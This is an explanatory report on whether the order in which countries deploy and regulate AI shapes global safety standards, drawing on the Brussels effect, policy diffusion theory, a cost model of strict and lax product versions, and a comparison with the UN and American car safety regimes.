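# How the order in which countries deploy AI shapes which safety standards become the global default

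## What is a global default standard, and why might the order of deployment matter?

A safety standard is a requirement that a product, or the company making it, has to meet. For example, car headlamps must fall within a set range of brightness, and a chatbot may have to disclose that it is a machine. Governments write some standards into law, while standards bodies and companies write others, which become binding only when a law or a contract refers to them. By the time a technology reaches a country, governments elsewhere have often written rules for it and manufacturers have designed products around those rules, so the country rarely chooses its standards from scratch.

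AI is spreading unevenly. In the first quarter of 2026, about 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI (chatbots and other systems that produce text, images or code), against 8.7% in Kenya, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Binding rules have also arrived unevenly. China issued measures on generative AI in 2023, the EU and South Korea passed broader laws in 2024, and many governments have passed nothing comparable. It is unclear whether this order affects the rules everyone else ends up with, or whether market size and political pressure would have produced the same result in any order.

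### Defaults in law and defaults in products

A global default is the standard that most products meet, or most countries require, when nobody makes a special choice. A standard is a default in law when most governments have much the same requirement in their statutes. It is a default in products when the version that companies ship, unless someone asks for another, meets the requirement regardless of local law. A country can have one without the other. If its regulator never checks, products there may not meet the legal requirement. Someone in a country with no AI statute may still see a label on an AI-made image, because the company built the label once for all its customers.

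Most of the writing on this subject concerns the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act two years before it became law. The paper distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in other markets, from a de jure effect, in which other countries adopt them into law. The first can make EU rules the default for products, and the second can make them the default in law.

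The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, thinks people use the phrase too loosely and distinguishes four effects. Some EU laws directly bind companies outside the EU if their actions have consequences inside it. Foreign legislatures imitate EU laws. Companies voluntarily apply EU rules to their worldwide operations. And EU ideas enter international agreements and technical standards, which other countries then write into their own law. The distinction matters when judging evidence. An American company that changes its service for European users to avoid an EU fine is obeying a foreign law, which isn't evidence that the EU's standard has become the default in Brazil.

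Whether the change reaches Brazil depends a good deal on divisibility, meaning how cheaply a company can sell a strict version in one market and a laxer one in another. Siegmann and Anderljung describe an expensive case, "early forking", in which a developer has to change a fundamental feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel. Selling one strict version everywhere may then cost less than maintaining two. An on-screen notice, by contrast, costs very little to vary, because a company can show it in one country and not in another.

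### Three dates for each country

An early deployer is a country where a technology came into wide use early, and an early regulator is a country or bloc that wrote binding rules for it early. A country can be one without being the other. A late adopter gets the technology, the rules or both after others have them. Sorting countries into these groups requires three dates: when the technology came into wide use, when legislators or regulators wrote a binding rule, and when that rule began to apply.

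The time between adopting an AI rule and applying it varies widely. Chinese regulators issued the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 10 July 2023, and the measures took effect 36 days later, on 15 August. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026), and the law took effect about thirteen months later. The EU has taken longest. It published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and the first prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025. The last duties, some of which legislators have since postponed, will apply from 2 August 2028, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) sets out. During this gap, companies can redesign their products and other governments can copy the text before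 anyone has seen how the rule works in practice.

The table counts AI as widely used in a country once 30% of people aged 15 to 64 use it, a threshold that 26 economies had crossed by March 2026, by Microsoft's count. The threshold is arbitrary, and a lower one would make several of the dates earlier. For the countries without a rule, the table relies on *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, in which Yoo (2026) reported in January 2026 that only the EU had a comprehensive AI regime before South Korea.

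| Place | Share using generative AI, first quarter of 2026 | Use passed 30% | Binding AI rule written | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17.5% (Romania) to 48.4% (Ireland) | Six member states by mid-2025, 13 by March 2026 | July 2024 | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 |
| South Korea | 37.1% | Second half of 2025 | December 2024 | January 2026 |
| United States | 31.3% | First quarter of 2026 | No comprehensive national law by January 2026 | None |
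| Brazil | 19.1% | Not yet | No comprehensive law by January 2026 | None |
| China | 16.4% (Microsoft); official figures are far higher | First half of 2025 on official figures; not yet on Microsoft's | July 2023 (generative AI only) | August 2023 |
| Kenya | 8.7% | Not yet | No comprehensive law by January 2026 | None |

The countries that use AI most are often not the first to regulate it. Of the ten economies with the highest share of users, four (Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands) are EU members, so they count as both early deployers and early regulators. The other six, led by the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, had no comprehensive AI law when South Korea's took effect. American companies make most of the best-known systems, yet the United States ranked 21st in use, and its binding AI rules come mainly from individual states such as Colorado and California. ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*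 (2026) reports that in Microsoft's second-quarter figures the United States was still 21st, at 33.0%, while South Korea rose to 40.6%.

China's position depends on which estimate is used. Microsoft estimates use from data that its software sends back, adjusted for device market share, internet access and population. It estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China, or roughly 150 million, were users in the first half of 2025. Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* reported that the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the whole population, including children and the old. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported that the official count had passed 700 million, more than half the population, by June 2026.

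The official figure is probably closer to the truth, because Chinese people mostly use domestic services that Microsoft is badly placed to observe. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited coverage in parts of China and notes that some countries are given a regional average instead of their own estimate. Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Ghana, all have exactly 10.1% in Microsoft's list. By either figure, China wrote its rule well before generative AI was widely used there. At the end of 2024, almost a year and a half after the measures took effect, the official count was about 249 million people, or some 18% of the population.

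"First" is ambiguous for rules too. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. That is fair, because the Chinese measures cover only generative services, but those measures were binding a year before the AI Act existed.

### Why the order might matter

Timing may matter because early rules can become the starting point for later ones and leave less room for alternatives. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's AI Act could matter most by giving the world its first influential working definition of trustworthy AI, which later regulators and engineers would start from. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU law, since it had often done so before, but that the AI rules China had already adopted left less room for European ones.

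Yet most of what they expected to give the EU influence has little to do with being early. They list the size of the EU market, the strictness of its rules, the competence of its regulators, customers who keep buying when compliance raises the price, and the cost of running two versions of a product. A bloc with the same features that regulated second might have much the same influence. The effects of timing and of these features are also hard to separate in the data, because the order of deployment is far from random. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between a country's share of AI users and its GDP, so comparing early countries with late ones mixes timing with wealth. Small countries that deployed early are a better test. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million people and the highest rate of use in the world, so if early use alone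 conferred influence, Emirati practice should be appearing in products elsewhere.

Suppliers also affect the order. The share of South Koreans using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after their legislature had passed its AI law. Microsoft links the rise to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than its predecessors. Koreans' heavy use of AI therefore depended partly on an American company's improvements to its product.

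A late adopter has three responses open to it:

- It can inherit an earlier rule and take it over more or less whole. New Zealand, for instance, accepts cars that meet European, Japanese, American or Australian standards.
- It can adapt the rule. South Korea regulates "high-impact" AI much as the EU regulates "high-risk" AI, but less prescriptively, and its ministry will generally hold off fines for at least the first year.
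- It can undercut the rule by offering lighter terms. Arizona's governor did this inside the United States in December 2016, when he welcomed Uber's self-driving cars days after California had revoked their registrations.

A government that sets no AI rules of its own usually still ends up with standards set elsewhere, but through the products its citizens use rather than its laws. Companies give those citizens whichever version of a product is cheapest to supply. That may be the strict version if it is hard to make separate versions for different countries, but it may well be the lax one if it is easy.

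### Kinds of rule, and who checks them

A product rule covers the finished product, so anyone who has the product can test whether it complies. A process rule covers how the company works while making it. South Korea's law contains both kinds. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* guidance for exporters, providers must label AI-generated output that people could mistake for reality (a product rule), and operators of high-impact systems must prepare risk-management plans and keep records (process rules).

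The EU relies heavily on process. Its AI Act states broad requirements, and European standards bodies fill in the detail through "harmonised standards". A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 the only harmonised standard they had published under the Act covered quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The European Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the same legal presumption.

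The difference affects which standard becomes the default. A company tends to have one quality department and one way of keeping records, so a process rule it adopts for Europe is likely to cover its other customers too. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected companies to extend requirements such as risk management and record-keeping abroad. But late adopters have difficulty seeing a company's processes from outside. A Kenyan regulator can look at a label, but would need the company's cooperation to learn how it assessed its risks.

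Governments also differ in when they check products. Under type approval, a government authority or its agent approves a product model before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules. The regulator checks afterwards by buying samples and investigating complaints, and can order recalls. Type approval catches faults before products reach the public but delays every new model. Self-certification is quicker, but it depends on the regulator having the money and willingness to punish false declarations.

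AI rules already use both approaches. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, Chinese providers must file with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This filing is roughly similar to type approval. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported that 748 generative AI services had completed it by the end of 2025. In the EU, which combines the two approaches, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, while outside bodies assess certain others.

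Type approval also produces an official certificate that another government can agree to accept. Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept products approved under another country's procedure. It lets a late adopter inherit the standard with little effort, since the testing has already been done elsewhere. Self-certification gives other governments less to recognise, because the regulator has approved nothing.

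### Cars as a comparison

Cars are the best available comparison because there is a record of countries choosing between safety standards for more than half a century. Large companies sell similar models in many countries, national law governs their safety, and two systems have competed for late adopters: type approval with mutual recognition, under a 1958 UN agreement, and American self-certification. Cars also show how long an early deployer can go without rules, since millions of Americans were driving for decades before Congress passed a vehicle safety act in 1966. The comparison is weaker in three ways. First, a government can stop a car at the border or refuse to register it, whereas an AI service arrives over a network and may have a million users before the government has dealt with the company at all. South Korea has tried to address this by requiring large foreign providers with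 no Korean office to appoint a local representative; one trigger is an average of a million daily users in the country. Second, a car is much the same a year after approval, while a company can change an AI model every few weeks, so a certificate may describe a system that no longer exists. This difference is shrinking as carmakers send software updates to vehicles already on the road. Third, car ownership took decades to spread from rich countries to poorer ones, whereas China's official count of generative AI users went from 249 million to over 700 million in eighteen months, so late adopters of AI have far less time to see how other countries' rules work.

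## How does an early rule reach a country that deploys later?

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to another "policy diffusion", and they often distinguish four mechanisms: competition, pressure from powerful states, imitation and learning. A foreign rule can also reach a country through the products it buys. A government with only a few years to watch other countries will depend on the quicker of these routes.

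### Why governments adopt each other's rules

The four mechanisms are hard to tell apart because each typically makes a government more likely to adopt a rule once its neighbours have done so. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tried to separate them by studying how smoking restrictions spread among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence for all four.

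Competition means that a government considers what it would lose or gain if its rule differed from its neighbours'. A city council may put off a smoking ban in restaurants if it thinks diners will drive to the next town. Competition can lower standards, as it did in American company law. A company can take its charter from any state and do business in all the others, so states competed for the revenue from charters by relaxing their requirements, and Delaware won, as Vogel and Kagan (2002) recount in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. Competition can also raise standards when a stricter rule attracts business.

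Powerful states can use trade terms, aid or sanctions to make others adopt a rule. Vogel and Kagan describe a comparison by the political scientist Beth Simmons that shows when such pressure is needed. When the dominant financial centres raised the amount of capital that banks must hold, other countries had their own reason to follow, because doing so helped them attract money. Rules against money laundering gave them no such reason, and some stood to gain by staying lax, so the financial centres had to apply pressure through international institutions. This kind of pressure depends little on order, since a powerful state can also use it to spread a rule that it wrote late. Pressure can also stop a rule from spreading. Many American states passed smoking laws that barred their cities from passing stricter ones, a strategy the tobacco industry promoted.

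A government imitates when it copies another government to resemble it, and learns when it copies a policy because it has seen the policy work. In Shipan and Volden's examples, a child imitates by jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did, and learns by keeping away from a hot burner after seeing someone touch it. They measured imitation by whether a city's nearest larger neighbour already had the policy, and learning by how widely other cities in the state had adopted it. The learning measure is loose because it captures how much a council could have learned, not whether it learned anything.

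Imitation faded sooner than the other effects. Smaller cities also imitated more, learned less and worried more about losing business to their neighbours. Countries may differ because they have no state government above them, but these findings suggest that small late adopters will tend to copy a prominent law soon after it appears. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, summarising studies of how liberal economic policies spread between countries, also found strong support for imitation, as well as for competition. They thought that textbook learning demanded more information than governments have.

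A government that copied the EU's AI Act in 2024 could only have been imitating the EU, rather than learning from the Act's results, because nobody had yet seen the Act work. Siegmann and Anderljung thought governments might copy it this early because of the EU's reputation for drafting laws well.

### How a strict market changes products elsewhere

David Vogel, of the University of California, Berkeley, described how companies can spread a strict rule from one country to another. He called this the "California effect", after the state whose strict limits on car emissions other American states went on to match. When a large, rich market adopts a strict rule for a product, foreign companies redesign the product so that they can keep selling there. They then lobby their own governments for the same rule, often alongside environmental groups. The rule would let them make one version in larger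 numbers, and it would force local rivals who haven't redesigned their products to catch up.

Foreign investors can have the same interest. As Perkins and Neumayer (2010) explain in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, a multinational that brings cleaner technology to its factories abroad may face local competitors that undercut it on price, and will want the government to hold them to the same standard.

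According to Vogel and Kagan, the California effect is most likely when the rule covers a product, the strict market is large relative to the other country's, complying costs little compared with losing access, and the other country exports mainly to places with much stricter rules. Two European trade restrictions show why cost matters. When the EU restricted fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, Canada tightened its rules, and the United States did so to a lesser degree. When the EU banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept its rules and lost an important export market, because changing how American farmers raise cattle would have cost far more.

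The argument is limited to product rules because steel from a dirty furnace is the same as steel from a clean one. A foreign buyer's government can't easily keep the dirty steel out, so the producer has no reason to clean up. AI companies may still follow one country's process rules abroad, because a software company may design a product once for all its customers, while a steelmaker can run a clean furnace in one country and a dirty one in another.

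Some evidence also suggests that California's influence on other states is narrow. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined each state's total spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Much of that spending has nothing to do with cars, so California may still have led on car emissions rules.

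Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, extended Vogel's idea to the EU and argued that market size alone isn't enough. Siegmann and Anderljung based their list of the EU's advantages on her five conditions, which a jurisdiction must meet before its rules can become global through markets:

- Its market must be so large that foreign companies can't afford to leave. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost nothing in Europe, but they did change what Korean and Japanese carmakers did.
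- Its regulators must have the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- It must want strict rules. A company can usually sell a strict product in a lax country but not a lax product in a strict one, so only the strictest rule can spread in this way.
- The rules must apply to something that can't move away. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules, whereas traders facing a European tax on financial transactions could trade elsewhere.
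- Divisibility must be low, for legal, technical or economic reasons. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, and the deal died everywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it. Dow decided to make all its chemicals to the EU standard, wherever it sold them.

None of these conditions concerns timing, and the EU often regulated second. Bradford notes that the United States set the global norms for consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s, and European companies adjusted to them. The EU then adopted tighter rules and replaced the United States in that role.

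Bradford and Vogel seem to disagree about cars. Car emissions are Vogel's best-known case, but Bradford uses them as an example of high divisibility, because carmakers fit different technology for different regions. Both can be right, depending on how many cars a company sells in the laxer markets.

### When the order decides

Bradford's last condition concerns the cost of making one version versus two. That comparison changes once a company has paid to build one of the versions, because it can't get the money back. Suppose a company sells a product in two countries, one that requires a strict version and one that accepts anything. A lax version costs b = 20 to build and m = 10 to maintain. The strict version costs c = 1 more per unit to produce, and the lax country buys q = 20 units. The company has to build the strict version for the strict country, so the cost of building it doesn't affect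 which version it sells in the lax country.

If the strict country opens first, the company already has a strict version when the lax country opens. Selling that version in the lax country costs an extra cq = 20, while creating a lax version would cost b + m = 30, so the company sells the strict version there too.

If the lax country opens first, the company builds the lax version and spends the 20. When it later builds the strict version for the strict country, it keeps the lax one as well, because keeping it costs m = 10 and replacing it costs cq = 20. The two cases have the same costs and rules and differ only in the order.

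More generally, when the strict country opens first, the strict version wins if cq is less than b + m. When the lax country opens first, the lax version survives if cq is more than m. The order decides the outcome only when both are true:

m < cq < b + m

In this example, cq has to lie between 10 and 30. The table shows one case inside that range, one below it and one above it.

| Units the lax country buys (q) | Extra cost of selling the strict version there (cq) | If the strict country opens first (a lax version would cost 30) | If the lax country opens first (keeping the lax version costs 10) |
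|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Strict | Strict |
| 20 | 20 | Strict | Lax |
| 40 | 40 | Lax | Lax |

The width of the band is b, the cost of building the lax version. When that cost is close to zero, as with removing an on-screen notice, the order in which countries deploy hardly matters.

One lax version can serve several countries, in which case q is the total they buy. If four lax countries bought 20 units each, cq would be 80, and the company would build a lax version in either order. So what one late adopter gets depends partly on how many others accept the same lax version. Total sales of the lax version shrink as countries adopt the strict rule, but the company will keep an existing lax version at sales too low to justify creating one. In the example, it would create a lax version only for more than 30 units, but would drop an existing one only when sales fell below 10.

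The order in which the two markets open also matters less than when the company learns what the strict rule will require. If the company knows before building anything, it compares 20 with 30 even if the lax country opens first, and chooses the strict version unless waiting for it would lose too many sales. So the date when legislators settle a text matters to some extent, as well as the date when it applies.

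An early lax version may not last. If the company redesigns the product from scratch, it has to pay the 20 again to keep a lax version, and the strict one is cheaper. The lax version keeps its advantage only if the company can reuse most of the old product. AI companies replace their models often, so a lax default may last longer in components they reuse than in the model itself.

The example assumes that buyers don't care which version they get. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that some customers would value compliance with EU rules as a sign of trustworthiness. If those customers would pay extra for compliance, c is effectively lower, and the strict version is the better choice in more cases.

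### Cheaper compliance, lessons and a say in the text

The extra cost per unit often falls with time. If c drops from 1 to 0.4 in the example, selling the strict version in the lax country costs 8, less than the 10 it costs to maintain the lax one. The company then drops the lax version even though it came first. Car emission rules followed roughly this course. The United States adopted strict limits in 1970 but delayed applying them because the technology wasn't available. Most other countries adopted comparable limits only from the mid-1980s, when the technology was available (Saikawa, 2013, *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*). A strict market also shows everyone else that manufacturers can comply at a reasonable cost, which the legal scholar Peter Swire calls the "demonstration effect". This weakens the argument that a rule is impossible to meet.

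Siegmann and Anderljung point out that companies would pay a significant share of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act only once. A company that has already paid that share for Europe can comply more cheaply with a similar law elsewhere, which makes such a law easier for a late adopter to pass. For the 2021 draft of the Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, which it called a theoretical maximum, while a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%.

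Late adopters can also avoid early regulators' mistakes, though only if they wait long enough to see them. The EU has already postponed some of the AI Act's duties, so a government that copied the original timetable in 2024 would have copied dates the EU has since abandoned. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects such revisions to be normal for AI. He draws on "experimentalist governance", a theory in which governments facing the same uncertain problem each write their own rules, monitor one another's results and copy selectively. The EU may therefore also change its rules in response to other countries' experience. Crum based this on the nature of AI and the open-ended wording of the Act, since it was too early in August 2025 to measure the Act's effects. If he is right, being early brings less lasting influence than the Brussels effect implies, because late adopters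 will take from the EU only what has worked.

Countries that regulate early can also shape common rules before they are settled. Vogel and Kagan describe Jonathan Golub's research on how this happened in the EU. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark had strict environmental standards for products, which made it hard for other members to sell there. To remove these barriers, the EU set common product standards close to the strict countries' level. The strict countries had no such leverage over factory pollution, because their rules on it couldn't keep goods out, and the common standards for factories often ended up close to those of the least strict members. An early national rule therefore gave a country a strong position only where the rule reduced other countries' sales.

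A country that deploys AI later can sometimes influence an earlier rule without having one of its own. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested in 2022 that foreign governments and AI companies might want to take a greater part in drafting the EU's rules, since some of those rules would affect them anyway. Once the text is final, they can only decide whether to copy it.

### Does market size explain it all?

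The order in which countries act plays almost no part in the account of Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University. In *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that a government's power to regulate the world economy comes from the size of its internal market. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, he writes that governments with large markets, at the time the United States and the EU, set the rules that others follow, and that an agreement between them is a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global rules.

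He tested this on four subjects. The United States and the EU agreed on the technical management of the internet, where coordination was easy and useful, and their coordination worked. They also agreed on stricter financial standards after the crises of the 1990s and promoted them through small groups of countries, although many developing countries faced high costs. They disagreed about genetically modified crops, and the rest of the world split between their two sets of rules. On drug patents, activists and developing countries won a public health exception in 2001, but the United States and the EU later narrowed it, partly through American trade deals with stricter terms.

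Drezner's argument implies that the order in which countries act is mostly a side effect of their size. Large, rich countries tend to write rules early because they have well-staffed regulators. Their rules then spread because their markets are large, and would have spread just as far if those countries had written them five years later.

This objection is serious because it explains most of the familiar cases without reference to dates, but it rests on little evidence. Bach (2007), reviewing *All Politics Is Global*, pointed out that the theory relies on a small sample of cases that were still developing, and that a world dominated by two large markets had existed for only twenty or thirty years. He also expected agreement to become harder as China and India grew. Friedlander (2026), in *The Limits of Great Power Economic Statecraft*, argues that great powers' ability to impose their regulations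 through market share has already peaked, and that middle powers will probably benefit.

Bradford and Drezner disagree about what happens when large markets adopt different rules. Bradford argues that if her conditions hold, the two sets of rules don't persist side by side, because companies apply the stricter one everywhere. The case of genetically modified crops partly supports both views. Governments split into two camps, as Drezner says. But some American farmers grow only varieties approved in the EU, because keeping two harvests separate from the field to the ship is expensive. Part of the market therefore moved towards the European standard, although neither standard became the legal default.

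Drezner's theory also allows timing to matter. He argues that governments find it harder to agree when domestic industries have invested heavily in the existing rules, especially in mature sectors. Such investment takes years to build up. If the governments of two large markets start negotiating before their industries have invested much, they may agree on a standard that they couldn't have agreed on ten years later. Timing could then determine whether negotiations succeed, even if market size determines which governments get to negotiate.

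Countries may pass similar AI laws simply because they face similar problems, so similarity alone doesn't show that an early rule influenced later ones. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes convergence, in which policies become more alike, from diffusion, the process by which one government's choice affects another's. To show that an early rule had an effect, researchers would need signs of diffusion, such as borrowed wording or lobbying by companies that already comply.

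If the country being copied was both early and large, even clear signs of copying would not show whether its timing or its market size mattered. Small countries that regulated early are a better test, because Drezner's theory gives no reason to expect their rules to spread to larger countries unless a great power adopts and promotes them. Researchers could also compare products that companies released in lax countries shortly before and shortly after a large market published a strict rule. If order matters, more of the earlier products should stay lax, at least until their next redesign. If only market size matters, whether a product came out before or after the rule was published should make no difference among countries of similar size.

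Researchers could also study what happens when one market overtakes another after a standard has settled. If companies and governments soon switch to the new leader's rules, market size determines which standard prevails, but if they keep the old standard for decades, early investment is holding it in place. The shift from American to European influence that Bradford describes is close to such a case, but the EU was admitting new members while it tightened its rules, so it is hard to separate the effect of its larger market from that of its stricter laws.

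## Why have more countries adopted UN car safety rules than American ones?

Few countries outside North America require the American car safety rules. Dozens have instead signed up to the rules that governments write together at WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation in Geneva. One might have expected the American rules to become the global default, because the United States deployed cars early, Congress regulated their safety in 1966, and the American market has been one of the largest in the world ever since. Part of the reason they didn't is that the two systems work differently.

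### Certifying a car in the United States

The American rules are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). Each covers one part of the car or one kind of crash: No. 108 deals with lamps, for example, and No. 208 with protecting people in frontal crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, writes and enforces them. The system relies on self-certification, and a new model goes through it like this:

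1. NHTSA publishes a standard, which sets out a test and the result a car must achieve, such as a limit on how far a crash may compress a dummy's chest.
2. The manufacturer decides how to satisfy itself that its cars would pass. It may crash prototypes, run simulations or do both.
3. The manufacturer fixes a label to each car declaring that it complies, and starts selling. No official has examined the model.
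4. NHTSA buys some cars from dealers and pays laboratories to test them. It also collects complaints from drivers and investigates suspicious patterns.
5. If a car fails a standard, or has a dangerous fault that no standard covers, the manufacturer must tell the owners and repair it free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall and seek fines if the manufacturer refuses.

NHTSA can test only a small share of the models on sale, so the system depends on manufacturers' fear of recalls, which can involve millions of cars. Copying the text of an American standard doesn't give another government that deterrent. If it relied on American labels, it would still need its own agency to deal with cars that turned out not to comply.

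### Approving a car under the 1958 Agreement

The UN system is older than the American one. European governments drew up a treaty in Geneva in March 1958, and it came into force in June 1959. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Uniform Conditions of Approval* (1965) reproduces the original text, which dealt only with equipment and parts. The treaty aimed to define conditions that a part could meet once to be approved in every member country. A 1995 revision extended the treaty's title to whole vehicles.

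Almost all of the treaty's technical rules are in the UN Regulations annexed to it, of which there were 184 by April 2026. A government that joins can choose which Regulations to apply. A manufacturer that wants to sell a headlamp takes a sample to a testing laboratory appointed by a country that applies the headlamp Regulation. If the sample passes, that country's authority issues an approval, and the manufacturer marks the headlamp with an E and the country's number. Every other party that applies the same Regulation must then accept the headlamp without testing it again. The authority that issued the approval must also check that the factory keeps making headlamps that match the sample.

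A country can therefore adopt the UN rules on headlamps without adopting those on brakes. It can also stop applying one Regulation without leaving the treaty. The EU reserved the right to do so when it joined in 1998, according to the declarations collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations*.

### The 1998 Agreement, which let the Americans in

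The United States couldn't easily join the 1958 Agreement, because it would have had to accept approvals from foreign authorities, while its own law leaves certification to manufacturers. Governments therefore drew up a parallel treaty, under which countries agree on Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) and each writes them into its own law. The treaty doesn't require mutual recognition, so a party can keep its own method of checking cars. The United States signed on the first day, 25 June 1998. The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* allowed the treaty to come into force quickly only if its first five parties included the European Community, Japan and the United States. The treaty came into force in August 2000 and now has 40 parties.

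NHTSA leads the American delegation to WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The United States has more power over a global technical regulation (GTR) than over a UN Regulation. Parties to the 1958 Agreement adopt UN Regulations by a qualified majority, whereas parties to the 1998 Agreement adopt GTRs by consensus, so a single objection can stop a GTR (European Commission, 2025).

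The drawback of this arrangement is that a GTR may change nothing. A government that votes for one has to start its own process for adopting it, but has no deadline for finishing. The treaty's preamble, according to the Australian Parliament's copy, also recognises each party's right to set stricter rules. In 2008 the United States joined the consensus for a GTR on protecting pedestrians, which deals with how hard a car's bonnet and bumper strike a person, but NHTSA did not propose a matching American standard until September 2024.

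Other governments use global technical regulations (GTRs) as a starting point for national rules. China, for example, is writing mandatory national standards for automated driving that add detail to a GTR adopted in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

### Which rules each country chose

By June 2026 the 1958 Agreement had 62 parties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. These were the EU and 61 countries, 37 of them outside the EU. The figure overstates how far UN rules have spread, because a country can join without accepting any UN Regulations. At least nine parties, including Australia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, declared when they joined that no UN Regulation would bind them yet. Cambodia accepted none when it joined in 2026. Mongolia, which joined the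 same year, made no declaration and so took on all 184, according to *Mongolia* in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

For almost forty years, only countries that lay at least partly in Europe joined the Agreement. Japan became the first exception in September 1998. It initially accepted five Regulations, covering reflectors, position lamps, fog lamps, horns and passenger car brakes, and has added many more since. Australia joined in 2000, New Zealand and South Africa in 2001, and South Korea in 2004. At least 17 countries in Asia, Africa and Oceania have joined since Japan did, eight of them since 2020.

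Australia joined the 1958 Agreement without accepting any UN Regulations and kept its own Australian Design Rules, many of which let manufacturers meet a UN Regulation instead. It began applying a number of UN Regulations under the treaty only in December 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1958 Agreement, of the annexed UN Regulations*. In 2026, its representative told a WP.29 working party that Australia still doesn't issue approvals itself, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

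China and India, the two most populous late adopters, joined only the 1998 Agreement, China in 2000 and India in 2006. Both modelled many of their national standards on UN Regulations but kept their own approval systems, so a car certified in Europe still needs Chinese approval to be sold in China.

No country in the Americas belongs to the 1958 Agreement. Canada has kept its safety standards close to the American ones for decades and joined the 1998 Agreement in 1999. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it has also unilaterally accepted one UN Regulation since 2013. Mexico belongs to neither agreement and admits cars certified to either set of rules. The six Gulf states also belong to neither. Their common standards draw on American and UN rules, and carmakers sell American and European models there.

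| Country | Joined the 1958 Agreement | Joined the 1998 Agreement | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1998 | 1999 | UN approvals under the Regulations it applies; since February 2026, also US-made cars certified in the United States |
| Australia | 2000 | 2008 | Its own rules, many of which allow UN Regulations as an alternative |
| South Korea | 2004 | 2000 | Its own rules, with self-certification; also US-made cars that meet FMVSS |
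| China | No | 2000 | Its own rules, many modelled on UN Regulations, with Chinese approval |
| India | No | 2006 | Its own rules, many modelled on UN Regulations, with Indian approval |
| Gulf states | No | No | Common Gulf standards that draw on both systems |
| Canada | No | 1999 | Its own rules, close to FMVSS |
| Mexico | No | No | Cars certified to American or UN rules |
| United States | No | 1999 | FMVSS only |

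UN rules are the default by number of countries, and they have influenced Chinese and Indian law, but a large share of the world's cars never goes through a UN approval. Countries outside the 1958 Agreement, above all China and the United States, account for roughly half of the world's new car sales.

### What made the UN rules easier to adopt

Who regulated first explains rather little. The Europeans had their treaty eight years before Congress acted, but in its early years it covered parts such as headlamps. The United States was ahead on protecting people in whole-car crashes, requiring frontal crash tests with dummies from the late 1980s, while the equivalent UN Regulation dates from 1995. If regulating first had been decisive, countries that began writing crash rules in the 1990s should have favoured the American ones. The treaty's early start didn't attract distant countries either,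 since Japan took four decades to join.

Market access seems a better explanation for the change in 1998. The EU joined the 1958 Agreement in January 1998 and accepted 78 UN Regulations as alternatives to the technical requirements in its own directives. By then, carmakers could meet much of EU vehicle law, which applied in 15 rich countries, by meeting UN Regulations. Japan, whose carmakers exported heavily to Europe, joined eight months later. The EU's accession gave Japan a stronger reason to join, but the timing doesn't prove that it led to Japan's decision, because a 1995 revision had also substantially changed the treaty.

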